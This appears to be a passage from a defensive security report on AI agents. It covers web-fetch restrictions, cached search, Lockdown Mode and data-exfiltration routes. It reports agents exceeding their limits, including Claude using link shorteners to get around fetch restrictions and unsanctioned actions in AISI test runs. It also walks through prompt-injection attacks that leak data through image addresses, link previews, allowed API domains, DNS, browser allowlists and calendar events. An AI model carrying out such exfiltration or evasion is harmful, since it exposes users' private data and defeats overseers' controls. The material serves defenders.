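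Anthropic likewise says the cache in its fetch tool is meant to improve performance, and warns that the cache's behaviour may change. RubyDoc.info's *Anthropic::Models::WebFetchTool20260309*, a reference page for a later version, lists a `use_cache` setting that lets developers bypass the saved copies. Because developers can bypass it, the cache can't serve as a security limit.

A tool that reads only stored copies can't fetch a missing page from the live web. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* explains that ChatGPT can't retrieve a page that is absent from OpenAI's index or cache, and that the user may have to paste or upload the text. AWS's *Web Search* describes a similar service in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running AI models. The service has separate search and fetch operations, which both use Amazon's own index and cache. If the fetch operation finds no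 copy, the model can notify the user or answer from the best information it has.

| Tool or setting | If there is no saved copy | Can the site's owner log a request? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's offline web search | ChatGPT can't retrieve the page | No |
| Web Search in Amazon Bedrock, by default | The model tells the user or answers without the page | No |
| Google's URL context tool | The tool fetches the live page | Yes |
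| Anthropic's fetch tool | The tool fetches the live page, if the conversation rule allows the address | Yes |

OpenAI and Amazon both use the word "cache" for what is really a store, so a developer can't tell the two apart by a feature's name and has to find out what the software does when it lacks a page.

OpenAI's products differ in whether they read live pages by default. In its programming interface, web search has live access unless the developer sets `external_web_access` to false. An older version of the tool, `web_search_preview`, ignores that setting and always has live access, so a developer who sets it to false in an old program may wrongly believe that the agent reads only stored pages. Agents built on OpenAI's platform can use live, cached or disabled search, and live is the default. Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's programming assistant, uses cached search by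 default in its standard sandbox modes, according to *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026).

To get live access through Amazon, a developer must leave the same `external_web_access` setting on and also hold a separate permission, which Amazon's standard access policy doesn't include. Without the permission, a request for live access produces an error, and the model continues with stored material. Amazon currently serves every page from its store even with the permission, but AWS says a future release may use the permission to allow live retrieval. A developer who grants it now, perhaps just to get rid of the error, could later find that the agent has live access.

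### How pages enter the store

The store, like the index behind OpenAI's index rule, must grow independently of what agents request. If the software queued missing addresses for the crawler, the crawler would request the address containing the lawyer's price some hours later, and the attacker would still receive it.

OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how a page first enters its store. *OpenAI is quietly building a hidden cached index for ChatGPT Search*, a post on the blog of the software vendor LLMrefs, describes how website owners can test whether opening a page live adds it to the store. The owner has OpenAI's search tool open the page live, waits a few minutes, and requests it again with live access switched off. If the second request succeeds, the first one probably added the page.

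Filling a store this way wouldn't cause an agent that can read only stored copies to leak the price, since that agent never makes the live request. But it could make poisoning easier. Instead of waiting for a crawler, an attacker could ask an agent with live access to open a hostile page, and other people's agents could then read the stored copy.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Stored pages are one part of Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI announced on 13 February 2026 for its enterprise, education, healthcare and teachers' plans. On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations might want the mode, but that most users don't need it.

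In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached content, and OpenAI says no live network requests leave the network it controls. OpenAI describes the restrictions as deterministic, meaning that software applies them every time, whatever the model has read.

Browsing is only one way for a request to get out, so Lockdown Mode restricts several others. The current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists these changes:

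- ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web, which blocks leaks through image addresses.
- Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, are unavailable.
- Users can't approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing window.
- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, although it can still work on files that the user uploads.

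Memory, image generation and the sharing of conversations continue as before, and the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex.

Apps, which connect ChatGPT to services such as mailboxes, complicate the guarantee. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and write actions (actions that change something) when these conflict with its protections. In workspaces managed by an organisation, an administrator decides which apps to allow, and the mode doesn't automatically switch them all off. OpenAI advises against using untrusted apps, and against allowing write actions if an attacker might be able to see their effects. The February announcement's statement about live requests therefore applies only to browsing, and an administrator can still leave another route open through apps.

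A user can also turn the mode off for a single chat. This helps when the store lacks a page the user needs, but a hijacked model could use its answer to urge the user to turn the mode off.

OpenAI says an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still change what ChatGPT does or make its answer wrong. It also doesn't guarantee that private data won't leak, and it lists apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

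### Fetching by document identifier

In a related design, the search tool returns an identifier for each document, and the fetch tool accepts only identifiers, not web addresses.

OpenAI asks for this design in connectors, programs that give ChatGPT access to an outside collection of documents. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* specifies two tools for a connector that works with Deep Research. `search` takes a query and returns an `id`, a title and a web address for each result. `fetch` takes one string, the `id`, and returns the document's full text. ChatGPT uses the web address to cite the document. For company documents, OpenAI tells developers to keep internal identifiers in the `id` field and to supply web addresses that a person can open.

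Suppose the lawyer's firm connects its archive in this way. A search returns an old memo with the identifier `doc-17`, the model passes that string to `fetch`, and the firm's server looks it up. If a hijacked model instead writes `doc-17-39500000` to try to leak a price of $39.5 million, the firm's server finds no such document and returns an error. The identifier contains no domain name, so the model can't direct the request to the attacker's server. WebGPT's numbered links also kept the model from writing addresses, but choosing a number opened a live page.

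The protection depends on how the server handles the string. MCPBundles (2025), a vendor of such connectors, uses identifiers that describe where a document is, and its server makes live calls to other services to fetch them. For example, `github:repo:my-org/my-repo` makes the server fetch a file from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Other identifiers lead to Slack messages or Salesforce records. Because the identifiers follow a pattern, a model could write one that no search had returned, unless the server checks for this.

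The user's own login limits what such a call can reach, so it is much less dangerous than opening any address on the web. But a server that accepted a full web address as an identifier and opened it would be an ordinary fetch tool. Notion's search tool had the same problem with queries. A strict server looks up each identifier in its own store and rejects any it doesn't find.

Even a strict server doesn't protect the user from its operator. The `search` tool accepts free text, so a hijacked model can put the price in a query, and a malicious operator can read it without waiting for a fetch. OpenAI warns that any MCP server may receive sensitive details from earlier in the conversation as part of a query. A dishonest developer can also build a tool that requests more than the task needs, such as OpenAI's example of a flight-schedule tool that requests the user's income and home address and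 a summary of the conversation.

Documents can contain malicious instructions even when the operator is honest. For example, if a connector gives access to customer-support requests, anyone who can submit a request can plant an instruction in it.

### What stored copies prevent

Paul's menu of links would fail if the agent read pages from a store. His server created most of the pages during the conversation, so the store would have no copies of them. Even if a crawler had saved them all beforehand, his server wouldn't have received the requests that spelled out his name.

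Reading stored copies also makes it safer for an agent to follow links, which Anthropic's tightened rule forbids. With OpenAI's offline search, an agent may still be able to move from one page to another if both are already stored, and the site owner learns nothing from the path it takes.

An agent that reads from a public store can't reach pages on the user's internal network. If an injection directs it to a company's administration page, the software looks for a saved copy instead of connecting to the machine. The exception is a store that an administrator has filled with internal documents. OpenAI rates such sources as a medium risk in Lockdown Mode, since they reduce outgoing requests but can still expose sensitive information.

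Reading a stored page can't change anything on the live site, so a hijacked agent can't confirm an account change by opening a link.

Finally, a store limits cloaking as a search index does, because the site's owner has to choose the text when the crawler visits. An owner who showed a hostile page only to the crawler would expose every agent that read the copy to the hostile text, but couldn't single out the lawyer.

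Stored copies also limit what an agent can do on its own initiative, without any attacker. In its *Incident Report* of August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs by agents with live internet access, though those agents could do much more than fetch pages, such as create accounts and send messages. An agent that can only read pages has far fewer ways to act. Claude sometimes used link-shortening services to get around the limits on its fetch tool, which an agent restricted to stored pages couldn't do.

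### What stored copies leave in place

Crawlers save hostile pages along with ordinary ones. OpenAI warns that its indexed and cached content can contain malicious instructions, as well as false or outdated information. So although Vaughan (2026), in *Indexed Web Search*, describes the material in Codex's cached mode as "crawled and sanitised", developers can't assume it is free of injections.

Search poisoning also works much as before, because fake sources that agree with one another on the live web still agree when they are stored. The lawyer's price may be safe, but her agent may still confidently report a condition the regulator never imposed.

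A store can even prolong the damage. A forum might delete a hostile comment within an hour, but the saved copy keeps it until the crawler returns, and OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh a given page by any set time. OpenAI's results also may not show when the crawler saved the page, so a user who follows the citation might find a corrected page and be unable to tell where the agent's mistake came from. However, a page an attacker published this morning can't affect the agent until it enters the store.

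The store's operator receives every query, as a search provider does, and also every requested address, including addresses that match no saved page. The lawyer's price could therefore appear in the operator's records. This may not add much exposure if the same company runs the model, since it already processes the conversation. Using one company for both can also reduce the number of companies involved. OpenAI says that offline search can help an organisation avoid sending queries to an outside search provider. AWS says that by default its Web Search sends no request data outside Amazon's systems to retrieve pages.

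The operator would have to be careful about what it told site owners. If it gave publishers a report like Google's Search Console, showing which saved pages agents had opened, the attacker with 4,096 blog posts could look for the hijacked agent's choices there instead of in a server log. Daily totals would hide the order of the visits and mix them with other agents' reading, but posts that no other agent had opened would still stand out.

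## Other routes by which data can leave the agent

If the lawyer's agent can open only stored copies of pages, its fetch tool never contacts the attacker's site. But a hijacked model can still leak her client's lowest price if her chat window displays images from the web. The model puts the price in the address of an image on the attacker's site, and the chat window sends that address to the site when it loads the image. ChatGPT could leak data this way in early 2023.

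A restricted fetch tool protects private data only if no other part of the system can send requests with fewer restrictions. The parts most likely to do so are the program that displays the agent's messages, the sandbox (an isolated environment) that runs its code, any browser it controls, and the apps that the user has connected to it. Different software makes the request in each case, so a limit on one doesn't cover the others.

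### Images and link previews

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that works with a user's email, chats and files. Microsoft says in its documentation that the agent asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, the company's chat program. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May 2026, reports that the agent didn't ask when the recipient was the user.

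In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user had uploaded a skill (a file of instructions for the agent) that someone had shared online. Five of its 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, those lines led the agent to collect links that let anyone download recent files without logging in. The agent put the links into image addresses on the attacker's server and posted the images to the user in Teams. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker.

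A web address can hold only a few sentences of text, but a download link can give access to a file of any length. The attack worked in all five trials, and PromptArmor confirmed that it also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, which leaked more documents than the default setting did. Five trials of one prepared attack don't show how often other attacks would succeed.

PromptArmor reported no fix from Microsoft but suggested that administrators block downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage service. Users then can't print or sync the affected files or open them in Word or Excel. Blocking downloads also doesn't affect the images, so a hijacked agent could presumably still use them to send out a price or a password.

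Link previews can leak data without the user clicking anything. When a message contains a web address, chat apps such as Slack and Telegram often request the page to show its title and a thumbnail. If an agent posts an address containing private data, this request sends the data to that site. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that OpenClaw, a popular agent that people talk to through chat apps, was vulnerable to this by default on Telegram. Setting `linkPreview` to `false` in OpenClaw's configuration file fixes the problem.

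The problem was already known. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, relayed Johann Rehberger's advice that apps posting to Slack can turn off link previews for each message. But the agent's developer has to use that option, since the chat company can only offer it. Even with previews off, the user may still click the link.

### Code sandboxes

Many agents can write and run programs, and a program can contact a server without using the fetch tool. Developers usually respond by limiting the sandbox's network access to a short list of domains.

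Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a list of permitted domains. It included `api.anthropic.com` because the product can't work without Anthropic's service. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use that entry. A Word document contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude ran a command that used the key to upload one of the user's files to Anthropic, and the file appeared in the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the domain was on the list, and nobody had to approve it.

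Rehberger had reported the same route in claude.ai's code environment in October 2025, noting that one upload could carry 30 megabytes. At 1,320 bits per address, an attacker would need about 180,000 page requests to move that much. According to Embrace The Red, he proposed fixing this by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic's eventual fix for Cowork works in much that way. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic, inside the virtual machine where the code runs. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries the token issued to that machine for that session, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

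Even if a sandbox blocks every website, data may still leave through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the network address behind a domain name. If code looks up `39500000.attacker.example`, the lookup normally travels to a name server that the owner of `attacker.example` controls. The attacker learns the price without the sandbox opening a web connection. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports such a hidden path out of ChatGPT's code sandbox. According to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026), OpenAI said it had already found the underlying problem itself, and finished deploying a fix on 20 February.

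A helper program outside the sandbox can also make requests on behalf of code inside it. Copilot Cowork had a service that copied files between its sandbox and outside storage and accepted a web address for each file. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a skill containing a malicious script that gave this service addresses on the attacker's server. The script received commands in the files that came back and sent out the results in further addresses. It could keep running after the user clicked stop. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the flaw.

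The script could steal data if the model simply ran it. Anthropic found another case in which the model's resistance to injection was little help. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so it didn't look like an injection. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would work in this case, such as blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of reach.

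These limits have to be set for each product. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode doesn't change network access in Codex, so someone who uses both has to restrict Codex separately.

### Browser tools

A browser tool lets an agent use web pages much as a person does, including clicking buttons and filling in forms, so it has more ways to send data than a fetch tool that only requests text.

Google's Antigravity, a program for writing software with AI agents, included a browser tool with a list of permitted sites. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, from November 2025, found that the default list contained webhook.site. Programmers use that site for testing because it gives anyone a web address and shows them every request sent there.

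PromptArmor hid instructions in one-point type on a page presented as a guide to connecting to an Oracle product. An agent following them would collect some code and the user's credentials, add them to a webhook.site address and open that address in the browser. The agent's file-reading tool was blocked from opening the credentials file, so the agent printed the file with a terminal command instead. The browser's allowlist permitted the webhook.site address, so the browser opened it with the data included.

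Removing webhook.site would have closed only one route. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* showed that the agent could also send credentials out through its page-reading tool and through images in the chat. Google warned users about data theft when they first opened Antigravity, listed known issues publicly, and said it was working on fixes. PromptArmor did not report its attack privately because Google already knew of the risk.

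The image route was still open in June 2026, when Odson and Morris used it to steal an API key (*Faking the Pipeline*, 2026). Antigravity first asked the user for approval to generate a "visual debug token", but did not show the command or the destination. An approval step protects the user only if software displays the actual request, because a hijacked model can describe it as something harmless.

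Google has tightened some defaults for companies that use Antigravity through Gemini Enterprise. In Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*, browser access is off by default. An administrator who turns it on can list the allowed addresses, but the list starts empty, and an empty list blocks nothing. The list applies only to the browser agent. By default, terminal commands run without approval and the local sandbox is off, so a hijacked agent could presumably use a command to reach a site that the browser list blocks.

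Claude Cowork has a similar gap between components. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* points out that Cowork's browser runs outside the sandbox and has access to sites where the user is logged in. It also notes that the sandbox's network controls don't apply to web search or web fetch. An administrator who checks only the sandbox's list would miss all three routes.

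### What a domain list permits

Because of the Cowork theft, Anthropic now thinks of each entry in the list of allowed domains as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function available at that domain. It had treated the list as a filter on destinations, but allowing `api.anthropic.com` also allowed uploads to anyone's Anthropic account.

Data can leave through any permitted site, even a reputable one, that accepts data from anyone and lets an outsider read it. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes an attack on Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, that used Google Forms. Superhuman let its assistant display images from `docs.google.com`, which also hosts Google Forms. Because Google Forms records data sent in a web address, a malicious email could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form.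 Superhuman fixed the flaw.

An approved domain can also become dangerous later. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, still permitted images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and received sales contacts from Salesforce's agent. Salesforce corrected its list of permitted domains and added a check on the links its agent produces.

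Before adding a domain to the list, a developer should find out whether strangers can open accounts, create forms, store files or read logs there, and whether the site forwards visitors elsewhere. If an agent needs such a site, the software has to check more than the domain. Anthropic's proxy, for example, checks whose token a request carries. The list also needs regular review because domains can change hands.

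### Connected apps

An agent with access to a calendar or mailbox can leak data without contacting the attacker's server. In January 2026, the security company Miggo reported such a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the attack, which began with a calendar invitation whose description contained instructions for Gemini.

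The attack took effect only when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then created a new event and wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into its description. Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026) explains that in many companies' set-ups, the event's participants could read the description, so the attacker could too. Google used a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but it missed this one. Google had mitigated the flaw by 19 January, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

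A fetch rule or domain list would not have stopped this, because Gemini wrote only to Google's own calendar. A more useful test is who can see the result of an action, and OpenAI uses it to rank apps in its guidance for Lockdown Mode. OpenAI rates a write action as high risk, even in a trusted app, if an attacker might see the effects, and as medium risk if only people the user trusts can see them. Reading from a trusted app is also medium risk, but at the lower end, because it changes nothing an outsider could observe. It can still supply the private data that another component sends out.

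### Checking an agent for ways out

A developer can look for these routes before an attacker does, in three steps:

1. List every component that can cause a request or put data where others can read it. Include helper services and the programs that display the agent's output.
2. For each one, find out who chooses the destination. If the model can write any part of it, assume that an attacker can choose that part.
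3. Find out who can see what arrives, including anyone who can open an account or read a log there.

Suppose the lawyer's agent has a search tool that refuses addresses, a fetch tool that applies the conversation rule and doesn't allow link following, a mailbox it can read and send from, and a code sandbox. The table applies the three steps to this agent.

| Component | Who chooses the destination | Who can see the data | What to change |
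|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | The developer, by choosing the search company | The search company | Nothing to stop the attacker, but the company still reads the queries |
| Fetch tool | The model, from addresses in the lawyer's messages, search results, emails and code output | The owner of the site it opens | Stop accepting addresses from emails and code output |
| Outgoing email | The model | The recipient | Have the lawyer approve each message, with the real recipient and full text on display |
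| Chat window and mail program | The model, if it can write images or links | The owner of the linked site | Turn off outside images and previews, and remove links the model wrote |
| Code sandbox | The model, through the code it writes | Anyone who can read data at a permitted site, or the owner of a name server | Block all network access, including name lookups |
| File service for the sandbox | The code, if the service accepts web addresses | The owner of the site at that address | Accept only identifiers for stored files |

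Email is the easiest way for data to leave this agent, since the model can send the price to the attacker. Letting it email known contacts without approval would also be unsafe, because those contacts probably include the other company's lawyers. But Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them, so the agent should ask the lawyer for approval only when it is about to send a message.

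The developer also has to check whether two components together create a route that neither has alone. If the agent can email the lawyer without approval, as Copilot Cowork could email its user, it can get around the conversation rule through her mailbox, just as it could with a notebook that the model can write in and read back. A sandbox running in the developer's own program could create the same problem by printing an address that contains the price, so the fetch tool in the table has to ignore addresses from both the mailbox and the sandbox.

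Finally, the developer can test the list by setting up a web server and a name server that record every request, giving the agent a made-up secret, and having each component try to send it to those servers. The test should include opening the agent's messages in the programs the lawyer uses, since an image or preview may not send anything until the message is opened. It should also include an attempt to send the secret to a second account on every permitted service, because a theft like the one from Claude Cowork would not appear in the developer's own server logs.

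## What the restrictions cost in usefulness

A rule about addresses applies whether or not the model has been hijacked, so the software that keeps a hijacked model from sending out the lawyer's price also stops a model that hasn't been hijacked from opening some of the pages she needs. How much usefulness is lost depends on the design and on whether a person is available when the agent gets stuck.

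### One figure under five designs

Suppose the regulator approved the merger on condition that the merged company sell some of its warehouses. The notice doesn't say how many, but it links to a PDF annex that does. The annex doesn't appear in search results. The lawyer asks her agent how many warehouses the company has to sell.

An agent that can only search will find the notice but can't open it or the annex. It can answer only if an excerpt from another source, such as a news report, mentions the number.

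Under the conversation rule with link following, the agent opens the notice, follows the link to the annex and answers. Without link following, it can read the notice, but the software blocks the annex. The agent then has to ask the lawyer to paste the annex's address into the chat, which permits the agent to open it. She should copy the address from the regulator's own page, because a hijacked model could give her one with her client's price added to the end, and pasting that address would permit the agent to open it.

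The index rule may let the agent open the annex even though no search returned it, because a search engine doesn't show every page its crawler has recorded. If the agent can read only stored copies, the crawler must have saved the PDF as well as recorded its address.

| Design | Result | What the lawyer may have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | Fails, unless another source's excerpt gives the number | Open the annex herself |
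| Conversation rule with link following | Succeeds | Nothing |
| Conversation rule without link following | Stops at the notice | Paste the annex's address |
| Index rule | Succeeds if the crawler has recorded the annex's exact address | Approve the address after a warning |
| Stored copies only | Succeeds if the store contains the annex | Download the PDF and upload it |

The only design that reliably finishes the task without help is the one Paul exploited to get personal details out of Claude.

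If the lawyer is at her desk, she can paste an address in a few seconds. The restriction is a much bigger problem if she leaves the agent to collect the same figure from fifty merger decisions overnight, because it could get stuck on every annex with nobody there to help.

### What full pages add to search results

Several studies have measured how much an agent loses when it can't open pages at all. In *Fetch-then-Explore*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the live web with 200 questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find. Some agents received only titles, addresses and excerpts, while others could also open pages, save them in a folder and look things up in them later.

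*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) matched 830 of the BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Its search tool returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents, and some agents could also open a whole document. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) used the same collection to compare search tools that return the start of each document with those that return the passages most relevant to the query.

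The table shows accuracy with and without page reading. The three live-web results come from Liu and colleagues, and the others use the BrowseComp-Plus collection.

| Model | What search returned | Accuracy, search only | Accuracy with page reading | Searches per question, without and with reading | Pages opened per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Live web excerpts | 27.5% | 44.5% | 70.2 and 58.3 | 5.4 |
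| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Live web excerpts | 37.5% | 52.5% | 76.4 and 62.8 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Live web excerpts | 62.0% | 70.5% | 101.1 and 66.9 | 10.7 |
| gpt-4.1 | Document openings | 35.4% | 43.6% | 8.7 and 10.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Document openings | 10.4% | 11.7% | 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Document openings | 47.6% | 52.9% | 29.0 and 24.6 | 1.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Document openings | 44.8% | 52.5% | 25.6 and 18.4 | 5.3 |
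| gpt-oss-20b | Relevant passages | 51.6% | 51.0% | 32.8 and 27.5 | 2.1 |

On the live web, page reading added 8.5 to 17 points. The strongest model gained least, and it answered 62% of the questions from excerpts alone. The exact gains are uncertain because the sample was small and Liu and colleagues reported the best of three runs for each agent. The gain was only 1.5 to 6 points with a tool that returned just one relevant piece of each page when the agent opened it.

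Finding the right documents was a bigger problem than reading them. When Chen, Ma and colleagues gave gpt-4.1 all the documents that supported each answer, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.6% when it had to search for the documents and could open them in full.

Page reading didn't help when the search tool already returned relevant passages. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, adding a reading tool lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.7 points with all four search methods tested. The paper suggests that the passages had made the tool redundant. Another likely reason is that whole documents filled the context window. With the reading tool, the share of runs that finished within the length limits fell from 96–98% to 85–90%, and unfinished runs scored zero. Among finished runs, accuracy was slightly higher with the tool for all four methods, although those runs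 may have had easier questions.

A good search tool can therefore replace some page reading. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham et al., 2026) tested this on BrowseComp-Plus with Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B, an open model trained for research. The model answered 62.6% of the questions correctly with a simple passage search, and 70.8% with a search tool that ranked passages more carefully and returned only the most relevant snippet from each. Accuracy reached 80.1% when the agent could also request more text around a snippet and the software stopped repeating snippets it had already shown. *CORE* didn't test those two additions separately.

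The extra text came only from documents that a search had already returned. A search company could supply such text from its own index, so an agent could read more of a page without sending a request to the site.

Snippets work less well for documents that depend on layout, as the regulator's annex might if it is mostly tables. *VisDocAgentBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on such documents. When the model had no tool for inspecting pages, the share of questions for which it ranked the right page first fell by 15.8 percentage points when it searched page images and by 21.7 points when it searched text extracted from them.

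Removing excerpts from search results also makes an agent less useful, because excerpts help it choose what to open. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) found that removing a 25-token excerpt from each result lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points, even though the agent could still see headings and fetch the text. Claude Code's search tool returns only titles and addresses, so it may lose some accuracy in the same way.

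Preventing agents from opening pages can protect against an attacker, but it may also reveal more to the search provider. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sent about 50% more queries when it could only search. Gurung and colleagues found that someone who sees all of an agent's queries can piece together private facts from them.

These studies compare agents that can read pages with agents that can't, so they don't measure how much the security rules themselves reduce usefulness. The conversation rule and the index rule allow many pages and refuse others, so either rule probably reduces usefulness less than removing page reading altogether. How much less depends on how often the agent needs a page that the rule refuses. BrowseComp-Plus can't be used to measure this, because its collection was built to include the supporting documents for every question. A better test would repeat the experiment by Liu and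 colleagues with each rule in place and count how often the software refused a page that contained the answer.

### Pages that the rules put out of reach

The index rule and stored copies can both miss new pages. If the regulator publishes its decision this morning, it might not be in the index or the store until the crawler's next visit. This delay matters most for questions about recent events.

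An agent that reads only from a public store also can't open private files through signed links, which contain a code that gives temporary access. Crawlers normally never see these links, so the agent can't open the file even if the user pastes the link. The user has to download the file and upload it, which is safer but takes longer.

An agent would have to construct the addresses of some pages. For example, a search for case 4471 in a regulator's case register might open an address ending in `?case=4471`. The agent may know the case number, but the conversation rule doesn't let it write the address. The index rule allows the address only if the crawler has already recorded it exactly, which is unlikely for a search result. Neither rule can distinguish a case number from a price. A developer who needs the register can build a separate tool that accepts only a case number and contacts only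 the regulator. A hijacked model could still enter the price as a case number, but the regulator would receive it, not the attacker.

Anthropic's fetch tool also doesn't support pages that build their content with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser. This limit comes from how the tool reads pages rather than from a security rule, but the agent still can't read those pages. A browser tool can, but it also creates many more ways to send data out.

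ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode removes whole features as well as pages. Deep Research, the natural choice for a long report on merger decisions, is unavailable, even for reading stored pages. On personal accounts, the mode also removes the personal finance feature and shopping agents. OpenAI warns that search results in Lockdown Mode may be limited, missing or out of date.

### Token costs and filtering by code

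Even when a rule allows a page, reading it costs money. Anthropic charges for the tokens in a fetched page, though not for the fetch itself. It estimates that an average page takes about 2,500 tokens and a large page of documentation about 25,000. If the regulator's annex is as long as a research paper, at about 125,000 tokens, the model has to read the equivalent of 50 average pages to find one number.

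The text then stays in the context window, and the model processes it again at each later step. If the agent made ten more tool calls after opening the annex, the model would process another 1.25 million tokens, although caching can make the repeated text cheaper to process.

A developer can limit the cost by cutting off long documents with the `max_content_tokens` setting, but the number of warehouses might be on the last page. A later version of the fetch tool therefore lets Claude filter a document before reading it, in four steps:

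1. Claude requests the page or PDF.
2. It writes a short program to pick out the parts it needs.
3. The program runs on the full text, outside the model's context window.
4. Only the program's output enters the context window.

For the annex, the program might search for "warehouse" and return the lines around each match. This could reduce 125,000 tokens to a few hundred. But if the annex calls the buildings "distribution sites", the program will find nothing, and Claude might wrongly conclude that the annex doesn't give the number.

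The agents that Liu and colleagues tested used a similar method. Opening a page saved its text in a file and returned only a short record to the agent, which could then search the file for a word or read part of it. If the word wasn't there, the agent could try another without reopening the page. When the team removed word search from the smallest of the three models, it had to page through documents to find what it needed, and its accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 44.5% to 37.0%.

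Filtering may keep some hostile text away from the model, but it isn't a security boundary. An attacker who expects a search for "warehouse" can put that word next to the planted instruction so that it gets through the filter. Filtering also requires a tool that runs code, and data could leak through that tool. By default, the filtering version doesn't qualify for Anthropic's option of retaining no customer data, so a developer who needs that option, as one working for a law firm might, has to turn filtering off.

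### Asking the user

When a rule blocks a useful page, the usual fallback is to ask the user. This works well if requests are rare, the software shows the full address and the user has time to check it. It works less well if the agent asks before every page, because a single task can then require many requests. In the live-web tests, agents opened 5 to 11 pages for each BrowseComp question and 11 to 15 for each WideSearch task, which involves filling in a large table.

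Products have also differed in whether they require the user's approval to fetch a page. Lee, Kim and colleagues examined eight widely used programming agents in *Takedown* (2025), keeping them anonymous while the vendors worked on fixes. They reported that one of the four agents with a built-in fetch tool, A4, fetched pages without approval, so a hijacked model could send out anything in its context, including the contents of open files. A4 could also read files elsewhere on the computer without approval, which gave an attacker much more to steal.

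Attackers could often make agents that did request approval stop doing so. A1 always requested approval before its own fetch tool opened a page, but it kept its approval setting in a project file that it could edit, so an injected instruction could make it turn off approval for every action. A1 also let each add-on set whether its tools needed approval. Of the ten most-installed add-ons that offered tools, seven didn't require it, including a web search tool from Microsoft. A3 left it to the model to determine whether a command needed approval, so an injected instruction could tell the model not to request it.

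Lee and colleagues stole data from anywhere on the computer through four of the eight agents, without the user doing or approving anything. They reported the problems to the vendors, and these products may have changed considerably since 2025. The problems with A1 and A3 still show that approval needs the same protection as an address rule. Software outside the model has to decide when to ask the user for approval, and the agent must not be able to change that setting.

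Even a permission prompt that always appears offers little protection if people approve nearly everything. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of this with 1,053 paid developers using Claude Code. Partway through each session, the developers saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command instead of the expected one. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands.

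Anthropic published the result to support its decision to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The testers may also have been less careful with a study task than they would be with their own work. And the prompt showed a command rather than a web request, so the test doesn't measure how often people would approve a dangerous address.

People might do even worse with addresses than with clearly dangerous commands, because an address can contain private data as a harmless-looking string, as Radware's did. If users refused such addresses at the same rate as the commands, asking for approval would stop only about one theft in seven. OpenAI's warning may work better because it appears only for unrecognised addresses, but OpenAI has published no figures on how often users heed it.

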